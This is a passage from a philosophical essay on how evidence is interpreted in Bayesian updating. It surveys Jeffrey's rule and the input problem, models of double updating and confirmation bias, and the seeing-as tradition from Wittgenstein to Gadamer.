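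When the cube looks red, her credence that it is red should rise to 0.95. This is 0.9 for normal light, in which she can trust how the cube looks, plus half of the 0.1 for the trick lamp. When she discovers the lamp, her credence should fall back to 0.5. Jeffrey's rule can't produce this drop if she applied it to "red" and "green". Before she looked, she gave the lamp a probability of 0.1 whether the cube was red or green. Rigidity keeps both probabilities at 0.1 after the cube looks red, so discovering the lamp doesn't change her odds between the colours, and her credence stays at 0.95. Konek proves more generally that a rigid update can't make something relevant to the alternatives if the agent considered it irrelevant to them before.

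If she sees the lamp first, her background beliefs keep the cube's look from moving her, and she stays at 0.5. Field's formula makes the order irrelevant, but at the cost of ignoring the lamp:

| How she fixes the input | Cube first, then lamp | Lamp first, then cube |
|---|---|---|
| By her background beliefs | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| By a fixed push, as Field proposed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reasonable credence that the cube is red | 0.50 | 0.50 |

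Weisberg's dilemma is that the inputs can be sensitive to background beliefs or make the order of learning irrelevant, but not both. According to Schwarz, Weisberg drew on an earlier result by Carl Wagner, which seems to imply that Field's proposal is the only systematic answer to the input problem that makes the order irrelevant.

Wagner himself disagreed with Weisberg's conclusion. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replied that Weisberg had applied Jeffrey's rule to a set of alternatives for which rigidity clearly fails, and that with suitable alternatives a later discovery can undo the effect of an experience. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denied that such cases are a problem for Bayesians. For Sabeen, suitable alternatives would combine the colour with the lighting. Suppose that the cube certainly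 looks its true colour in normal light, and is equally likely to look red or green under the lamp:

| Alternative | Before | After the cube looks red |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, normal light | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Green cube, normal light | 0.45 | 0 |
| Red cube, trick lamp | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Green cube, trick lamp | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Her credence in red is still 0.95, but because the two trick-lamp rows are equal, seeing the lamp lowers it to 0.5. It also ends at 0.5 if she sees the lamp first. This is a good reply to the charge that Jeffrey's rule forbids such a change of mind, but it requires her to have thought of the lamp in advance, and Konek thinks that almost any experience can come under suspicion in some such way. The same problem arises when the evidence is only about appearances. In Gallow's example, Sabeen takes only "the cube appears red" as her evidence, then learns that someone has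 given her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how colours appear to her. Wagner's reply also leaves Carnap's worry unanswered, since the figures in the last column still need a source.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Gallow proposes that the input an experience supplies can instead be a list of pairs, each consisting of a background theory and the evidence the agent has if that theory is true. Sabeen's list has two pairs. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if she is under the trick lamp, she has no evidence about its colour.

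If she conditionalized on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", she would remove only the second row of the table and scale up the other three. Her credence in the trick lamp would then rise from 0.1 to 0.18 merely because the cube looked red, which gave her no reason to suspect a lamp. If she instead updates separately under each theory and leaves her credences about the lighting alone, she gets the table's last column. Gallow's approach thus builds in the dependence on background beliefs that Weisberg thought updating rules couldn't accommodate, and it reduces to conditionalization when the evidence is the same under every theory. But the pairs are now the input. Gallow accepts that an agent may have no beliefs about which pairs her experience supplies, and may not be in a position to know. He describes the input more accurately but doesn't explain how an experience comes to supply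 it.

Schwarz goes further in his answer, asking how one would design a robot that stores probabilities about its surroundings and revises them in response to its sensors. A small cube nearby and a large one further away can produce the same signal, so the robot can't tell from the signal alone which is there. The designer could attach fixed probabilities to the possible causes of each signal, but then every new signal would erase whatever the robot had learned before. A better design stores how probable each signal is in each situation and applies Bayes' theorem. If the robot should also be able to learn that its sensors behave differently in different places, it must assign credences to the signals too.

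The robot doesn't need to know any electronics for this. Schwarz gives it an extra set of "imaginary" propositions, one for each possible signal, which can be bare labels such as A, B and C. Formally, each basic possibility becomes a pair consisting of a state of the world and a label. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching label and conditionalizes on it. Its credences about the world then normally change as Jeffrey's rule requires, and the earlier connections between labels and states of the world determine the new credences.

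Schwarz works through the tablecloth example with three colours. The robot starts with a credence of 1/3 in each of red, green and blue. It gives the signal's label a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. After the signal, its credences are 1/2 for green and 1/4 for each of the others. If it then expects to receive the same signal when it looks again from the same spot, the second look barely changes its credences, which answers Garber's objection. In Sabeen's case, suppose the label is certain given a red cube in normal light, impossible given a green cube in normal light, and equally probable given either cube under the lamp. Ordinary conditionalization on the label then yields the last column of the table.

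The drawback is that the model needs certainties that aren't about anything in the usual sense. Schwarz doubts that imaginary propositions need to be true or false, and prefers not to call an agent's probabilities for them beliefs. These probabilities record how she is disposed to change her beliefs about the world when a signal arrives. He also concludes that no interpretation of a sensory signal is right or wrong once and for all, since the same signal can reasonably lead to very different beliefs in agents with different priors. His model can't guarantee sensible results, because a robot that connects its labels with the world in a bizarre way will draw bizarre conclusions without breaking the rule.

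Konek proposes an updating rule built on conditional chance estimates. An agent's conditional chance estimate for X given Y is their best estimate, supposing Y is true, of the objective probability of X given Y. Konek argues that the rule makes explicit how the effect of an experience depends on background beliefs. The rule can also turn "you have been leaning on your elbow" from an irrelevant remark into a reason to calm down. He shows that it is equivalent to a restricted form of superconditioning, which represents a shift of credences as conditionalization in a larger space of possibilities.

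Konek's argument for the rule concerns accuracy, meaning how close credences are to the truth. Anyone who updates differently will have a series of credences that is worse than some series that follows the rule, judged by every possible assignment of chances. The agent has to bring estimates about chances to each experience, as well as credences about hearts and elbows. Konek also claims that no series following the rule is open to this criticism, so the argument can't be used to distinguish someone who takes a tingling arm seriously for good reasons from someone who follows the rule with foolish estimates.

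### Doing without evidence

Gallow and Schwarz both try to replace E with something else. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, start without any such input. They assume only that an agent has credences about how reliably she would carry out various plans for forming beliefs, and they look for the plan with the highest expected accuracy. The ideal plan would be to believe all and only truths, but someone who tried to follow it would often end up certain of falsehoods.

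In one of their examples, a man waits in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. If it is the friend, he always recognises her. If it is a stranger, he is equally likely to respond as he would to his friend or as he would to a stranger, and he can't tell by introspection that he is guessing. This gives three possibilities:

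| Who comes in | How he responds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | As to a friend | 1/2 |
| Stranger | As to a friend | 1/4 |
| Stranger | As to a stranger | 1/4 |

When his friend comes in, he does best on average if he has planned for a credence of 2/3 that it is her, because the visitor is a stranger on a third of the occasions when he responds as he would to a friend. This is so even though her arrival seems to give him conclusive evidence that it is her. He should plan for certainty only when a stranger comes in, and then he should be certain that it is a stranger. When his friend arrives, the best plan raises his credence from 1/2 to 2/3 without making him certain of anything new.

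Sometimes the same method produces something like ordinary evidence. If an agent reads a clock with an unmarked dial and is equally likely to guess the right position or either of its neighbours, the best plan is to conditionalize on the set of three positions around the pointer. Isaacs and Russell conclude that a theory of updating shouldn't assume evidence at the start, because the agent's evidence, if any, is a result of the analysis and depends on how well the agent can tell situations apart.

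In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz praises Isaacs and Russell's proofs but doubts that every available way of updating amounts to planning to follow a rule. He also distinguishes imperfect senses from imperfect reasoning. A faulty thermometer doesn't make anyone irrational. For imperfect reasoning, he considers Isaacs and Russell's example of a man who can keep his credence about his brother's admission to a music school only at 0, 0.5 or 1. One can work out which of these would serve the man best, but Schwarz thinks all three are wrong if his evidence supports 0.8.

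Isaacs and Russell don't entirely remove the input. The man's 2/3 depends on his prior estimate of how often he mistakes strangers for his friend, which plays much the same role as Schwarz's probabilities for signals. They note the similarity and add that the "guess" in their model needn't correspond to anything in the agent's mind.

### Where an agent's evidence begins

The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended entering uncertain inputs as virtual evidence. The agent acts as if some evidence e had shifted her credences, but she doesn't describe e or include it among the propositions she has credences about. She specifies only how much more probable e is on one hypothesis than on another, and multiplies her odds by that ratio. For the first glimpse of the cloth, the ratio is 7 to 2 in favour of green. If information from her housemate then favours blue by 2 to 1, her odds on green become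 3/7 × 7/2 × 1/2, or 3 to 4, and her credence is 0.43. She would reach the same figure if she heard from the housemate first. If the two inputs had instead fixed her credence at particular values, the later one would have replaced the earlier.

The ratio plays the same role as Field's push, but the agent can judge it afresh each time. She can treat a second look from the same spot as virtual evidence with a ratio of 1 to 1, which avoids the result Garber objected to. This makes virtual evidence a convenient way to combine information from several sources when nobody can say exactly what the information was, but it doesn't explain where the ratios come from.

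A classical Bayesian may find this suspicious, since a shift of 7 to 2 should have a cause the agent could learn about. A follower of Jeffrey can reply that conditionalization also takes its observations from outside, and that it is hard to find a stage at which they are certain. The retina combines and sharpens what its receptors detect before anything reaches the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and later visual areas receive only what earlier ones have processed. Nothing marks the point where an outside event becomes an observation.

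The classical Bayesian has a good response. Any updating process has to start from something. The agent can conditionalize on having received a message that the cloth is green, rather than on the cloth's being green, and allow for bad eyes and dim light in the probability of getting that message from a blue cloth. If noise corrupts the message after the agent receives it, the updating itself has gone wrong. Jeffrey's followers need a starting point too. A camera delivers light readings unless someone builds it to convert them into likelihood ratios, in which case the conversion happens in the camera.

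So an agent that learns through its senses has a boundary at which input starts to count as evidence, but it may not be able to represent what crosses that boundary. The histopathologist's eyes and brain convert patterns of light into a shift of credence, but she has no proposition that describes those patterns. An agent with a proposition for every sensory message would need a model of its own senses as well as of the world, and that model may be far too large for it to hold. A boundary at the senses also doesn't explain how someone changes his mind by thinking, as Einstein did when he derived the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

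### A gap in the norms or a missing model of the senses

Schwarz's robot shows that the input problem can be solved if an agent also has probabilities connecting signals with the world. Many philosophers have thought the problem insoluble, and it may well be if the agent has only credences in ordinary propositions. With the added probabilities, the agent's credences determine how each signal changes its beliefs, so it needs no separate act of interpretation before updating. Sabeen interprets the red look of the cube one way in normal light and another way under the lamp, and a single application of conditionalization covers both. To this extent, the problem shows only that Jeffrey's theory lacked a model of the senses.

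The model doesn't guarantee that the agent's interpretation is reasonable. Schwarz imagines a scientist who sees a strip of litmus paper turn red and becomes confident that it is blue, or that Johannes Kepler poisoned the astronomer Tycho Brahe. With strange enough priors, she could conditionalize perfectly all her life and still reach these conclusions. Schwarz accepts that something beyond the probability rules must rule out such priors, and he mentions three candidates without choosing between them. There may be basic norms of evidence that nothing further explains. Perhaps a state counts as a belief about red things partly because red things normally cause it. Or an agent's probabilities may be justified when they match how reliably a signal accompanies a situation.

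According to Konek, Jeffrey thought that people learn to read slides and litmus strips through laboratory training, and that a formal theory of rationality didn't have to cover that skill. Christensen thought this left an important part of justification outside the theory. Christensen has the better argument, because it would be natural to call the scientist's conclusion about Kepler unreasonable, and not merely unskilled. So the norms do have a gap, but it is in the requirements on prior credences, where Bayesians have a gap anyway. The same gap lets a person with odd enough priors treat a long run of sunrises as a sign that the sun won't rise tomorrow, even though no one doubts what a sunrise looks like.

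Schwarz's model also assumes that every distinct signal gets its own label. Human eyes produce far too many patterns of activity for anyone to store a probability for each in every situation, so a real nervous system has to treat many patterns as the same. If two patterns get the same label, conditionalizing on that label cannot separate them. A student who learns to tell apart two kinds of cell that used to look identical to her may therefore be changing how she sorts signals, and that sorting happens before she has anything to conditionalize on.

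## The view that limited minds interpret first and update second

People often have to act on a signal before they know what it means, and they soon forget its details. Some economists and psychologists think people therefore settle on one interpretation, remember only that, and update on it as if it were what they had observed.

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. She can reasonably consider what she already knows about the student, so she may give a strong student a higher mark than a weak one for much the same answer. But she makes a mistake if she later treats the difference in marks as further evidence that one student is better, because the difference comes only from her earlier opinion and she would be counting that opinion twice. This mistake is called double updating, in which someone uses a prior belief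 to interpret an ambiguous signal and then updates on the interpretation as if it were the signal.

### Two people and one series of signals

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) modeled this process in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. An agent wants to know which of two states of the world, A or B, is true. She receives a series of signals. A signal *a* is evidence for A and a signal *b* is evidence for B, and each matches the true state with probability p, which is greater than 1/2. Noise blurs a fraction π of the signals, which she sees only as *ab*. The noise is equally common in both states, so an *ab* is no evidence for either, and a Bayesian who remembered everything would ignore it.

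The agent in the model interprets each *ab* as soon as she sees it. In the simplest version, she stores it as *a* if she currently thinks A is more likely and as *b* if she thinks B is. She doesn't record that it was unclear. She then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the stored signals.

In the paper's example, p is 2/3 and half of the signals are ambiguous. A stored *a* doubles the agent's odds on A, because it is twice as probable if A is true, and a stored *b* halves them. Two agents who start with credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in A see the same ten signals:

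| Signal | First agent stores | Her credence in A | Second agent stores | His credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.750 | | 0.250 |
| *a* | *a* | 0.857 | *a* | 0.400 |
| *ab* | *a* | 0.923 | *b* | 0.250 |
| *ab* | *a* | 0.960 | *b* | 0.143 |
| *b* | *b* | 0.923 | *b* | 0.077 |
| *a* | *a* | 0.960 | *a* | 0.143 |
| *ab* | *a* | 0.980 | *b* | 0.077 |
| *a* | *a* | 0.990 | *a* | 0.143 |
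| *ab* | *a* | 0.995 | *b* | 0.077 |
| *ab* | *a* | 0.997 | *b* | 0.040 |
| *b* | *b* | 0.995 | *b* | 0.020 |

Only five of these signals are clear, three for A and two for B. Agents who remembered which signals were unclear would double their odds on A overall, ending with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.40 for A. Both would move towards A, whereas the agents in the table become almost certain of opposite conclusions.

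The order of the signals also matters. An agent who begins very slightly in favour of A would store this series as eight *a*'s and two *b*'s. If the two clear *b*'s came first, then the ambiguous signals, then the clear *a*'s, she would store seven *b*'s and three *a*'s. Conditionalizing on the original signals gives the same result in either order.

### How a false belief can last

Suppose A is true but the agent favours B. She stores an *a* only when a signal is clear and correct, which has probability (1 − π)p, and she stores everything else as *b*. If (1 − π)p is below 1/2, most of what she stores supports her false belief, so on average she grows more confident of it. This happens when π is greater than (p − 1/2)/p, which is 1/4 in the example. Below that threshold, she eventually learns the truth whatever she believed at the start.

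In the example, half of the signals are ambiguous, which is well above the threshold. Two thirds of the clear signals favour A, but only one third of the signals that the agent stores do. A lucky run of clear *a*'s could still change her mind. If A is true, the model implies that an agent who gives A a starting probability of 1/4 will become ever more certain of B with probability 7/9, while one who starts at 3/4 will become certain of A with probability 44/45. Ideal Bayesians can also disagree for ever if they are unsure how the signals relate to the truth, but these agents know exactly how reliable a clear signal is and fail to learn because of what they store.

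Fryer and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent estimates a quantity instead of choosing between two readings. Suppose her estimate is 0, a signal indicates 10, and she trusts the two equally. A Bayesian would move to 5. This agent first interprets the signal as 5, halfway between what it indicates and what she expected, and then averages that reading with her estimate again, which gives 2.5. A Bayesian's initial estimate loses weight as signals accumulate, but hers always keeps at least half of the total weight, and the first signal keeps at least a sixth. So double updating doesn't require an agent to treat her reading as certain.

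### Misreading clear evidence

The agent in Rabin and Schrag's earlier model makes a cruder mistake. She starts with equal credences in two hypotheses and receives only clear signals. When a signal conflicts with the hypothesis she currently favours, she has a fixed probability q of misreading it as support for that hypothesis. She always reads supporting signals correctly, and she doesn't know she has this bias. If q is 1, she permanently favours whichever hypothesis her first signal supports.

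Suppose a teacher wants to know whether Marta or Bart is cleverer. Each signal she gets is correct with probability 2/3, but she misreads half of the signals that conflict with her current opinion. She reads three signals as favouring Marta and then two as favouring Bart, so her credence that Marta is cleverer is 2/3. By Rabin and Schrag's formula, someone who knew about her bias and the order of the signals would put it at only 0.44. She may have misread the second and third signals, but she must have read the last two correctly, because they went against her opinion. If she had read the two signals for Bart first and then the three for Marta, her credence would still be 2/3, but the informed observer's would be 0.76. Confirmation bias usually makes people overconfident, but someone who has only just changed her mind tends to be less confident than she should be.

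The two models behave the same way in the long run, because storing an ambiguous signal according to one's current belief has the same effect as sometimes misreading a clear one. Fryer, Harms and Jackson explain the misreading, which the earlier model assumed, as the result of agents guessing what unclear signals mean and then forgetting that they guessed.

In both models, the agent interprets each signal once and never reinterprets it. Rabin and Schrag mention a suggestion by the economist Roger Lagunoff that a person who finally gives up a long-held view sometimes goes back over the old evidence and sees that "the signs were there all along". To do this, a person must have kept more of the original signals than the agents in these models do.

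### When it makes sense to commit

Settling on a reading is often the best thing to do at the time. A teacher has to give the unclear answer some mark. In their model, Fryer and colleagues give the agent a point each time she correctly identifies the signal behind the noise, though she doesn't immediately find out whether she was right. She identifies an ambiguous signal correctly with probability p if she guesses in line with the true state, and with probability 1 − p otherwise. Following her current belief is close to the best possible strategy if she cares little about future points, or if she begins nearly certain and so doesn't expect to learn much.

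A patient agent can avoid the trap by tossing a coin to interpret each ambiguous signal for a long initial period. Her readings then favour neither state, so the clear signals determine what she comes to believe. She scores less during this period because she is right about only half of the ambiguous signals. Afterwards she follows her belief, which by then is very probably correct. Fryer and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient agent can get as close as she likes to the score of someone who knew the true state all along. She could also toss the coin only when she is unsure, and follow her belief when her credence is near 0 or 1.

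An agent with a better memory wouldn't need the coin. She could act on her best guess about each signal and still remember that it was a guess. In *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning*, Bhui proposes that interpreting ambiguous outcomes in line with current beliefs may also speed up learning. The process is similar to how statisticians fill in missing data with plausible values. It would help only if the learner's beliefs were already roughly right.

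### What people did with mixed evidence

Fryer, Harms and Jackson tested their model online with 608 people. Participants rated, from −8 to 8, how strongly they believed that the death penalty deters murder and that human activity causes rising temperatures. For each topic they read summaries of six real studies. People in a pilot had rated two as clearly in favour, two as clearly against and two as in the middle. After each summary, participants rated what it gave evidence for, without looking back at it. They then stated their belief again.

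People's prior beliefs did affect their ratings. People at opposite ends of the belief scale differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in how they rated a summary. When each kind of summary was analyzed separately, the difference was between 0.8 and 2.1 points on the 16-point scale, so even people with extreme and opposite views largely agreed about what a study showed. The effect should be easiest to find in the unclear summaries. For those, Fryer and colleagues report in their appendix that, once they controlled for demographic differences, the effect was only marginally significant for the death penalty and no longer statistically significant for climate change.

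An ideal Bayesian would also let her prior affect how she interprets an unclear study. Double updating differs because mixed evidence then drives people further from the middle. The six summaries averaged out close to neutral on both topics, so a Bayesian who considered only the question itself should have ended no further from zero than she began. But 22.9% of participants ended further from zero on climate change, 31.3% on the death penalty, and 45.6% on at least one topic. The paper's headline figure of more than half uses distance from the participants' average final belief instead. On that measure, the share is 32.9% for each topic and 55.1% for at least one. Beliefs about climate change also became significantly more spread out overall, but beliefs about the death penalty did not.

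These results fit the model but don't strongly support it. People who answer the same question twice on a 16-point scale will sometimes give a more extreme answer the second time by chance, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything. Most participants didn't polarize on either topic taken alone. The model also predicts that a belief will bias how people rate both summaries that agree with it and summaries that disagree, but Fryer and colleagues point out that they found a clear effect only for summaries that agreed.

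Polarization was much clearer in the 1979 death penalty study that inspired this experiment. From a pool of 151 students, Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. They also asked the students to report how much the evidence had changed their minds, and people may be poor judges of that. Rabin and Schrag report another objection, from the economist Jeff Ely, that the two groups may have differed all along in how they interpret this sort of evidence, whatever they believed at the time.

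A 1983 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Paget Gross avoids Ely's objection, because the experimenters created the difference in belief themselves. Seventy students judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Some saw her in a poor neighbourhood and others in a comfortable one, and their average estimates were 3.90 and 4.29 school grades. Other students saw her in one of the same two neighbourhoods, and then all watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success. Their average estimates were 3.71 and 4.67. The groups were small, but the video more than doubled the gap.

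Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found in *Learning and Confirmation Bias* that confirmation bias reinforced clients' first impressions of financial advisers. We would expect this if people with limited memories use unclear signals to confirm what they already think.

### Who launched the missile?

These studies don't show whether people commit to a reading before they update. A problem that Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) designed for *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence* comes closer to showing this. Two nations have each tested six missiles, one with a single success and the other with four. Another missile then explodes successfully on their shared border, and nobody knows who launched it. The 255 participants had to say whether they would change their estimate of either nation's ability.

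In the control group, which went straight to this question, 35% raised only their estimate of the stronger nation, as if they were certain it had launched the missile. About 14% raised both estimates equally, and 12.5% raised both but the stronger nation's more. Another 21% changed neither, and most of them explained that they didn't know who had launched it.

Dewitt and colleagues count equal increases as correct and classify larger increases for the stronger nation as double updating, which is doubtful. If every success rate was equally probable before the tests, the estimates after six launches are 25% for the weaker nation and 62.5% for the stronger, and the probability that the stronger nation launched the new missile is 0.71. The stronger nation's estimate would rise by 4.2 points if it had certainly launched the missile, so on average it should rise by 0.71 × 4.2, or 3.0 points. The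 weaker nation's should rise by 0.29 × 8.3, or 2.4 points. Strictly speaking, the people who raised both estimates, but raised the stronger nation's by more, were right, although the difference is so small that few of them can have worked it out. The calculation also shows that one can correctly interpret the explosion before updating, provided that one keeps the probability of each interpretation.

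Raising only the stronger nation's estimate is a mistake on any assumptions of this kind, and this mistake is the study's most informative result. In another group, participants first gave separate probabilities that each nation had launched the missile. Their average answers were 77.7% and 22.1%, close to the 80% and 20% that the raw success rates suggest. Yet about a third of the people who gave graded probabilities, in this group and a similar one, then raised only the stronger nation's estimate. They interpreted the explosion sensibly but dropped their uncertainty when they used the interpretation. This is good evidence for a separate step, because someone doing one continuous calculation would have had no point at which to drop it. Six participants wrote that the stronger nation now had five successes out of seven.

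Asking people to choose the likelier nation did not significantly change how many made this error. This fits poorly with Fryer, Harms and Jackson's prediction that people polarize faster if they often have to take a position on unclear signals. But people may take a position on the explosion even when they aren't asked to. The experiment also used only one signal, whereas the prediction concerns many.

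### The same bias without a separate reading

In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that never settles on a reading but still develops confirmation bias. Suppose a woman's neighbour tells her that vaccines are dangerous. She uses Bayes' rule to update two beliefs at once, one about vaccines and one about how reliable the neighbour is. The two beliefs are now connected, so if she later learned that vaccines were safe, she should trust him less. Pilgrim and colleagues propose that after each piece of information, people forget such connections and keep only a separate credence for each belief.

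An agent could not remember all the connections. To cover 300 yes-or-no questions about the world, it would need a credence for each of roughly 10⁹⁰ combinations of answers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Storing a separate credence for each answer takes only 600 numbers.

Forgetting does real damage, as one can see by using the paper's figures for the woman and her neighbour. A reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. She begins with a credence of 0.5 that vaccines are dangerous and 0.5 that any given source is reliable. Her neighbour gives her five separate pieces of information against vaccines, and then a new acquaintance gives her five in their favour:

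| | After the neighbour | After the acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| She remembers the connections | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| She forgets them after each piece | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The two sources balance exactly, so she should finish where she started. If she forgets the connections, she first comes to trust the neighbour because he agrees with her, then becomes surer about vaccines because she trusts him. When the acquaintance then speaks, she finds him unreliable and mostly discounts what he says. Like the teacher with her exam marks, she uses an opinion to support itself. But she updated on the raw signal every time and never ruled out either possibility about each source's reliability.

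Two people who differ only in their initial view of vaccines can also polarize in this model, even if they trust the sources equally at first. So confirmation bias or polarization isn't enough to show that people interpret in a separate step. People may just lose some information after each signal, such as the fact that the signal was unclear, as in the model of Fryer and colleagues, or the connection between two beliefs.

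Pilgrim and colleagues find support in a simulated presidential election that David Redlawsk ran in 2002. Some participants formed impressions of the candidates as they went along. When they learned something negative about a candidate they preferred, they rated that candidate more highly. Redlawsk told other participants to remember the information for a test and to be ready to justify their choice. Their ratings fell, as one would expect. The first group could have forgotten the connections between their beliefs or stored their interpretations without the uncertainty, since remembering the original information prevents both problems. Redlawsk himself thought that the second group was more motivated to be accurate. To reproduce his result, Pilgrim and colleagues also had to assume that unreliable sources are wrong more often than they are right.

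### Is it only a cheap approximation?

A Bayesian can accept all of these findings. People can't carry out the full calculation, so they do something simpler. Settling on a reading would then be a detail of how the mind computes, like whether the cash register uses binary or Arabic notation, and full updating would still be the function the mind approximates.

This reply works well for the missile problem, where one rounded guess does limited harm, but it is less convincing for a long series of signals. An approximation should normally stay near the right answer, but above the threshold in Fryer, Harms and Jackson's model, more evidence can take the agent further from it. In their example, the second agent is closer to the right answer after two signals than after ten, when his credence in A is 0.02 but would have been 0.40 if he had remembered which signals were unclear.

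The strategy does much better when judged by how many points the agent scores rather than by how accurate her credences are. For an impatient agent with a poor memory, it is nearly the best available. The right way to interpret a signal then depends partly on how much she cares about the future, so in this model, interpreting an unclear signal is partly a decision about what to do. Under conditionalization, by contrast, two people with the same credences and the same evidence should arrive at the same new credences, however patient they are. A Bayesian can reply that decision theory already covers such choices, and that the agent errs only by storing her choice as evidence. This is a fair reply, but it means that a limited agent needs more than an updating rule to determine how she should interpret what she observes.

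The approximation reply also assumes that the agent knows the possible readings from the start. This is true of the agents in all three models, but people have to think of the readings themselves, and they seem to be bad at noticing which ones are missing. Rabin and Schrag cite a 1981 study by Mehle and colleagues, which found that people relied too heavily on the specific hypotheses they had in mind to explain data, because they didn't think of the many others that could explain it.

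Early guesses can also get in the way of better ones. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus, always stopping at the same degree of sharpness. Less than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one. Bruner and Potter attributed part of the difference to the difficulty of rejecting wrong hypotheses formed from poor evidence. Weighing those hypotheses more exactly wouldn't have helped anyone who had not yet thought of the right one.

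## The view that interpretation is taking something as something

The people in Bruner and Potter's experiment couldn't give any weight to the right answer until they had thought of it. On the fourth view, every credence depends on an earlier step of this kind. Before a man can ask how likely it is that his friend is annoyed, he has to take the marks on his phone as a message from her. Taking them that way makes her mood relevant and the typeface irrelevant. Philosophers who hold this view conclude that a reading, in this basic sense, fixes what counts as a possibility, what is relevant and what needs explaining, and is not itself a belief with a probability.

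### Seeing one drawing in two ways

Ludwig Wittgenstein's best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a line drawing that one can see as a duck facing left or as a rabbit facing right. He called these two ways of seeing it aspects. He introduced the idea with a simpler case, which Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit.2* (2021) quotes. Someone looks at a face and suddenly realises how much it resembles another: "I see that it has not changed; and yet I see it differently."

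Suppose a woman knows all about the drawing, and is certain that it consists of ink lines that fit both animals. As she looks, she stops seeing a duck and starts seeing a rabbit, although she has learned nothing about the drawing and has no reason to change any credence. McGinn's *Understanding the Duck-Rabbit* points out that the same lines look like a beak at one moment and like ears at the next. Wittgenstein held that what she perceives when the new aspect appears is not a property of the drawing but "an internal relation between it and other objects" (quoted by mfok (2012) in *The aspect-blind*). She now sees the drawing as belonging with pictures of rabbits.

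Wittgenstein also asked whether someone could be "aspect-blind" and never have this experience. Such a person could still know that the drawing fits both animals and have the same credences about it as everyone else. If so, seeing the rabbit involves more than having certain credences.

In Wittgenstein's own vocabulary, the woman isn't interpreting. He wrote that when people interpret, they form hypotheses, which may prove false. Someone who took the dress in the photograph to be white was wrong about the dress, but someone who sees the duck-rabbit as a rabbit has made no claim about the drawing that could be wrong. The fourth view depends on a broader use of "interpretation" that also covers seeing-as.

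A Bayesian can reply that the woman's visual system may have its own probabilities and may switch between two hypotheses that fit the lines equally well. That could well explain why the drawing flips, but the flip still wouldn't be a change in what she believes. So the example shows that how a person sees something can vary while her credences stay the same. It doesn't show that every observation involves seeing something as something. Wittgenstein thought it would make no sense for someone at the dinner table to announce that he now saw his knife and fork *as* a knife and fork.

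### What scientists see

The philosopher of science N. R. Hanson extended the point to scientific observation, which he called "theory-laden". In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he imagined Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Tycho believes that the sun circles a stationary earth, and Kepler believes that the earth turns. Hanson argued that although their eyes receive the same light, Tycho sees the sun climbing and Kepler sees the horizon dropping away from it. He rejected the suggestion that they both see a yellow disc and then interpret it differently, because neither man interprets as a second step after seeing.

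As Child recounts in *Wittgenstein, Seeing-As, and Novelty*, Thomas Kuhn compared a change of scientific paradigm to the switch from seeing the duck-rabbit picture as a duck to seeing it as a rabbit. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn denied that scientists on the two sides of a revolution merely interpret the same fixed data differently.

His example is a stone swinging on a chain. Followers of Aristotle saw a heavy body moving toward its natural resting place while the chain held it back, so they attended to the stone's weight, the height to which someone had raised it and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo saw a pendulum, a body that could almost repeat the same motion forever, so he attended to the length of the chain, the angle of the swing and the time each swing took. He concluded that this time hardly depends on the angle. An Aristotelian who recorded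 only heights and stopping times could conditionalize on every record without discovering this, because the records would include no times for single swings.

Both notebooks could in principle be derived from a single record of the stone's position at each moment, and a Bayesian can say that this record is the fixed data. Kuhn thought that nobody had managed to describe observations in a language free of theory, and that scientists don't begin with such a language anyway. The Bayesian is right that the two sets of measurements don't contradict each other and that one large space of possibilities could include both. But the complete record alone wouldn't give anyone a reason to measure the time between turning points. In the pendulum case, the theory determined which questions Galileo asked, and the answers could still have surprised him. This claim is weaker and much more plausible than the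 claim that scientists see whatever their theories predict.

Kuhn recognised a limit to his comparison. Someone looking at the duck-rabbit can switch back and forth, and can check that the lines on the page haven't moved. A scientist after a revolution usually can't switch back at will, and can check what they see only against further observations.

### The part and the whole

Martin Heidegger gave the most general version of the claim. In section 32 of *Being and Time* (1927), he argued that people encounter a thing as a table, a door or a bridge from the start, rather than first perceiving a bare object and then attaching a meaning to it. A person who does so relies on three things he already has: a grasp of the setting the thing belongs to, an angle from which he approaches it, and concepts for understanding it. In the next section, Heidegger added that such interpreting need not involve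 any statement. A carpenter who finds a hammer too heavy may put it down and reach for another, taking the first as unsuitable for the job without forming the sentence "this hammer is too heavy".

Many Bayesians can largely accommodate the carpenter because they treat credences as dispositions to act. When he swaps hammers, he acts as if he were confident that the other would work better. Heidegger's stronger point is that nobody could swap hammers for this reason without already being familiar with a workshop and how its tools are used.

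Hans-Georg Gadamer applied this to reading in *Truth and Method* (1960). He argued that a reader projects a meaning for the whole text as soon as the first words make some sense, and revises it as she reads on. She has to start from judgements she brings with her, which he provocatively called prejudices. She also expects the text to hang together and to say something true, so she notices a problem when it doesn't. This movement between part and whole is the hermeneutic circle, which Mantzavinos, in *Hermeneutics*, traces to the philologist Friedrich Ast in 1808.

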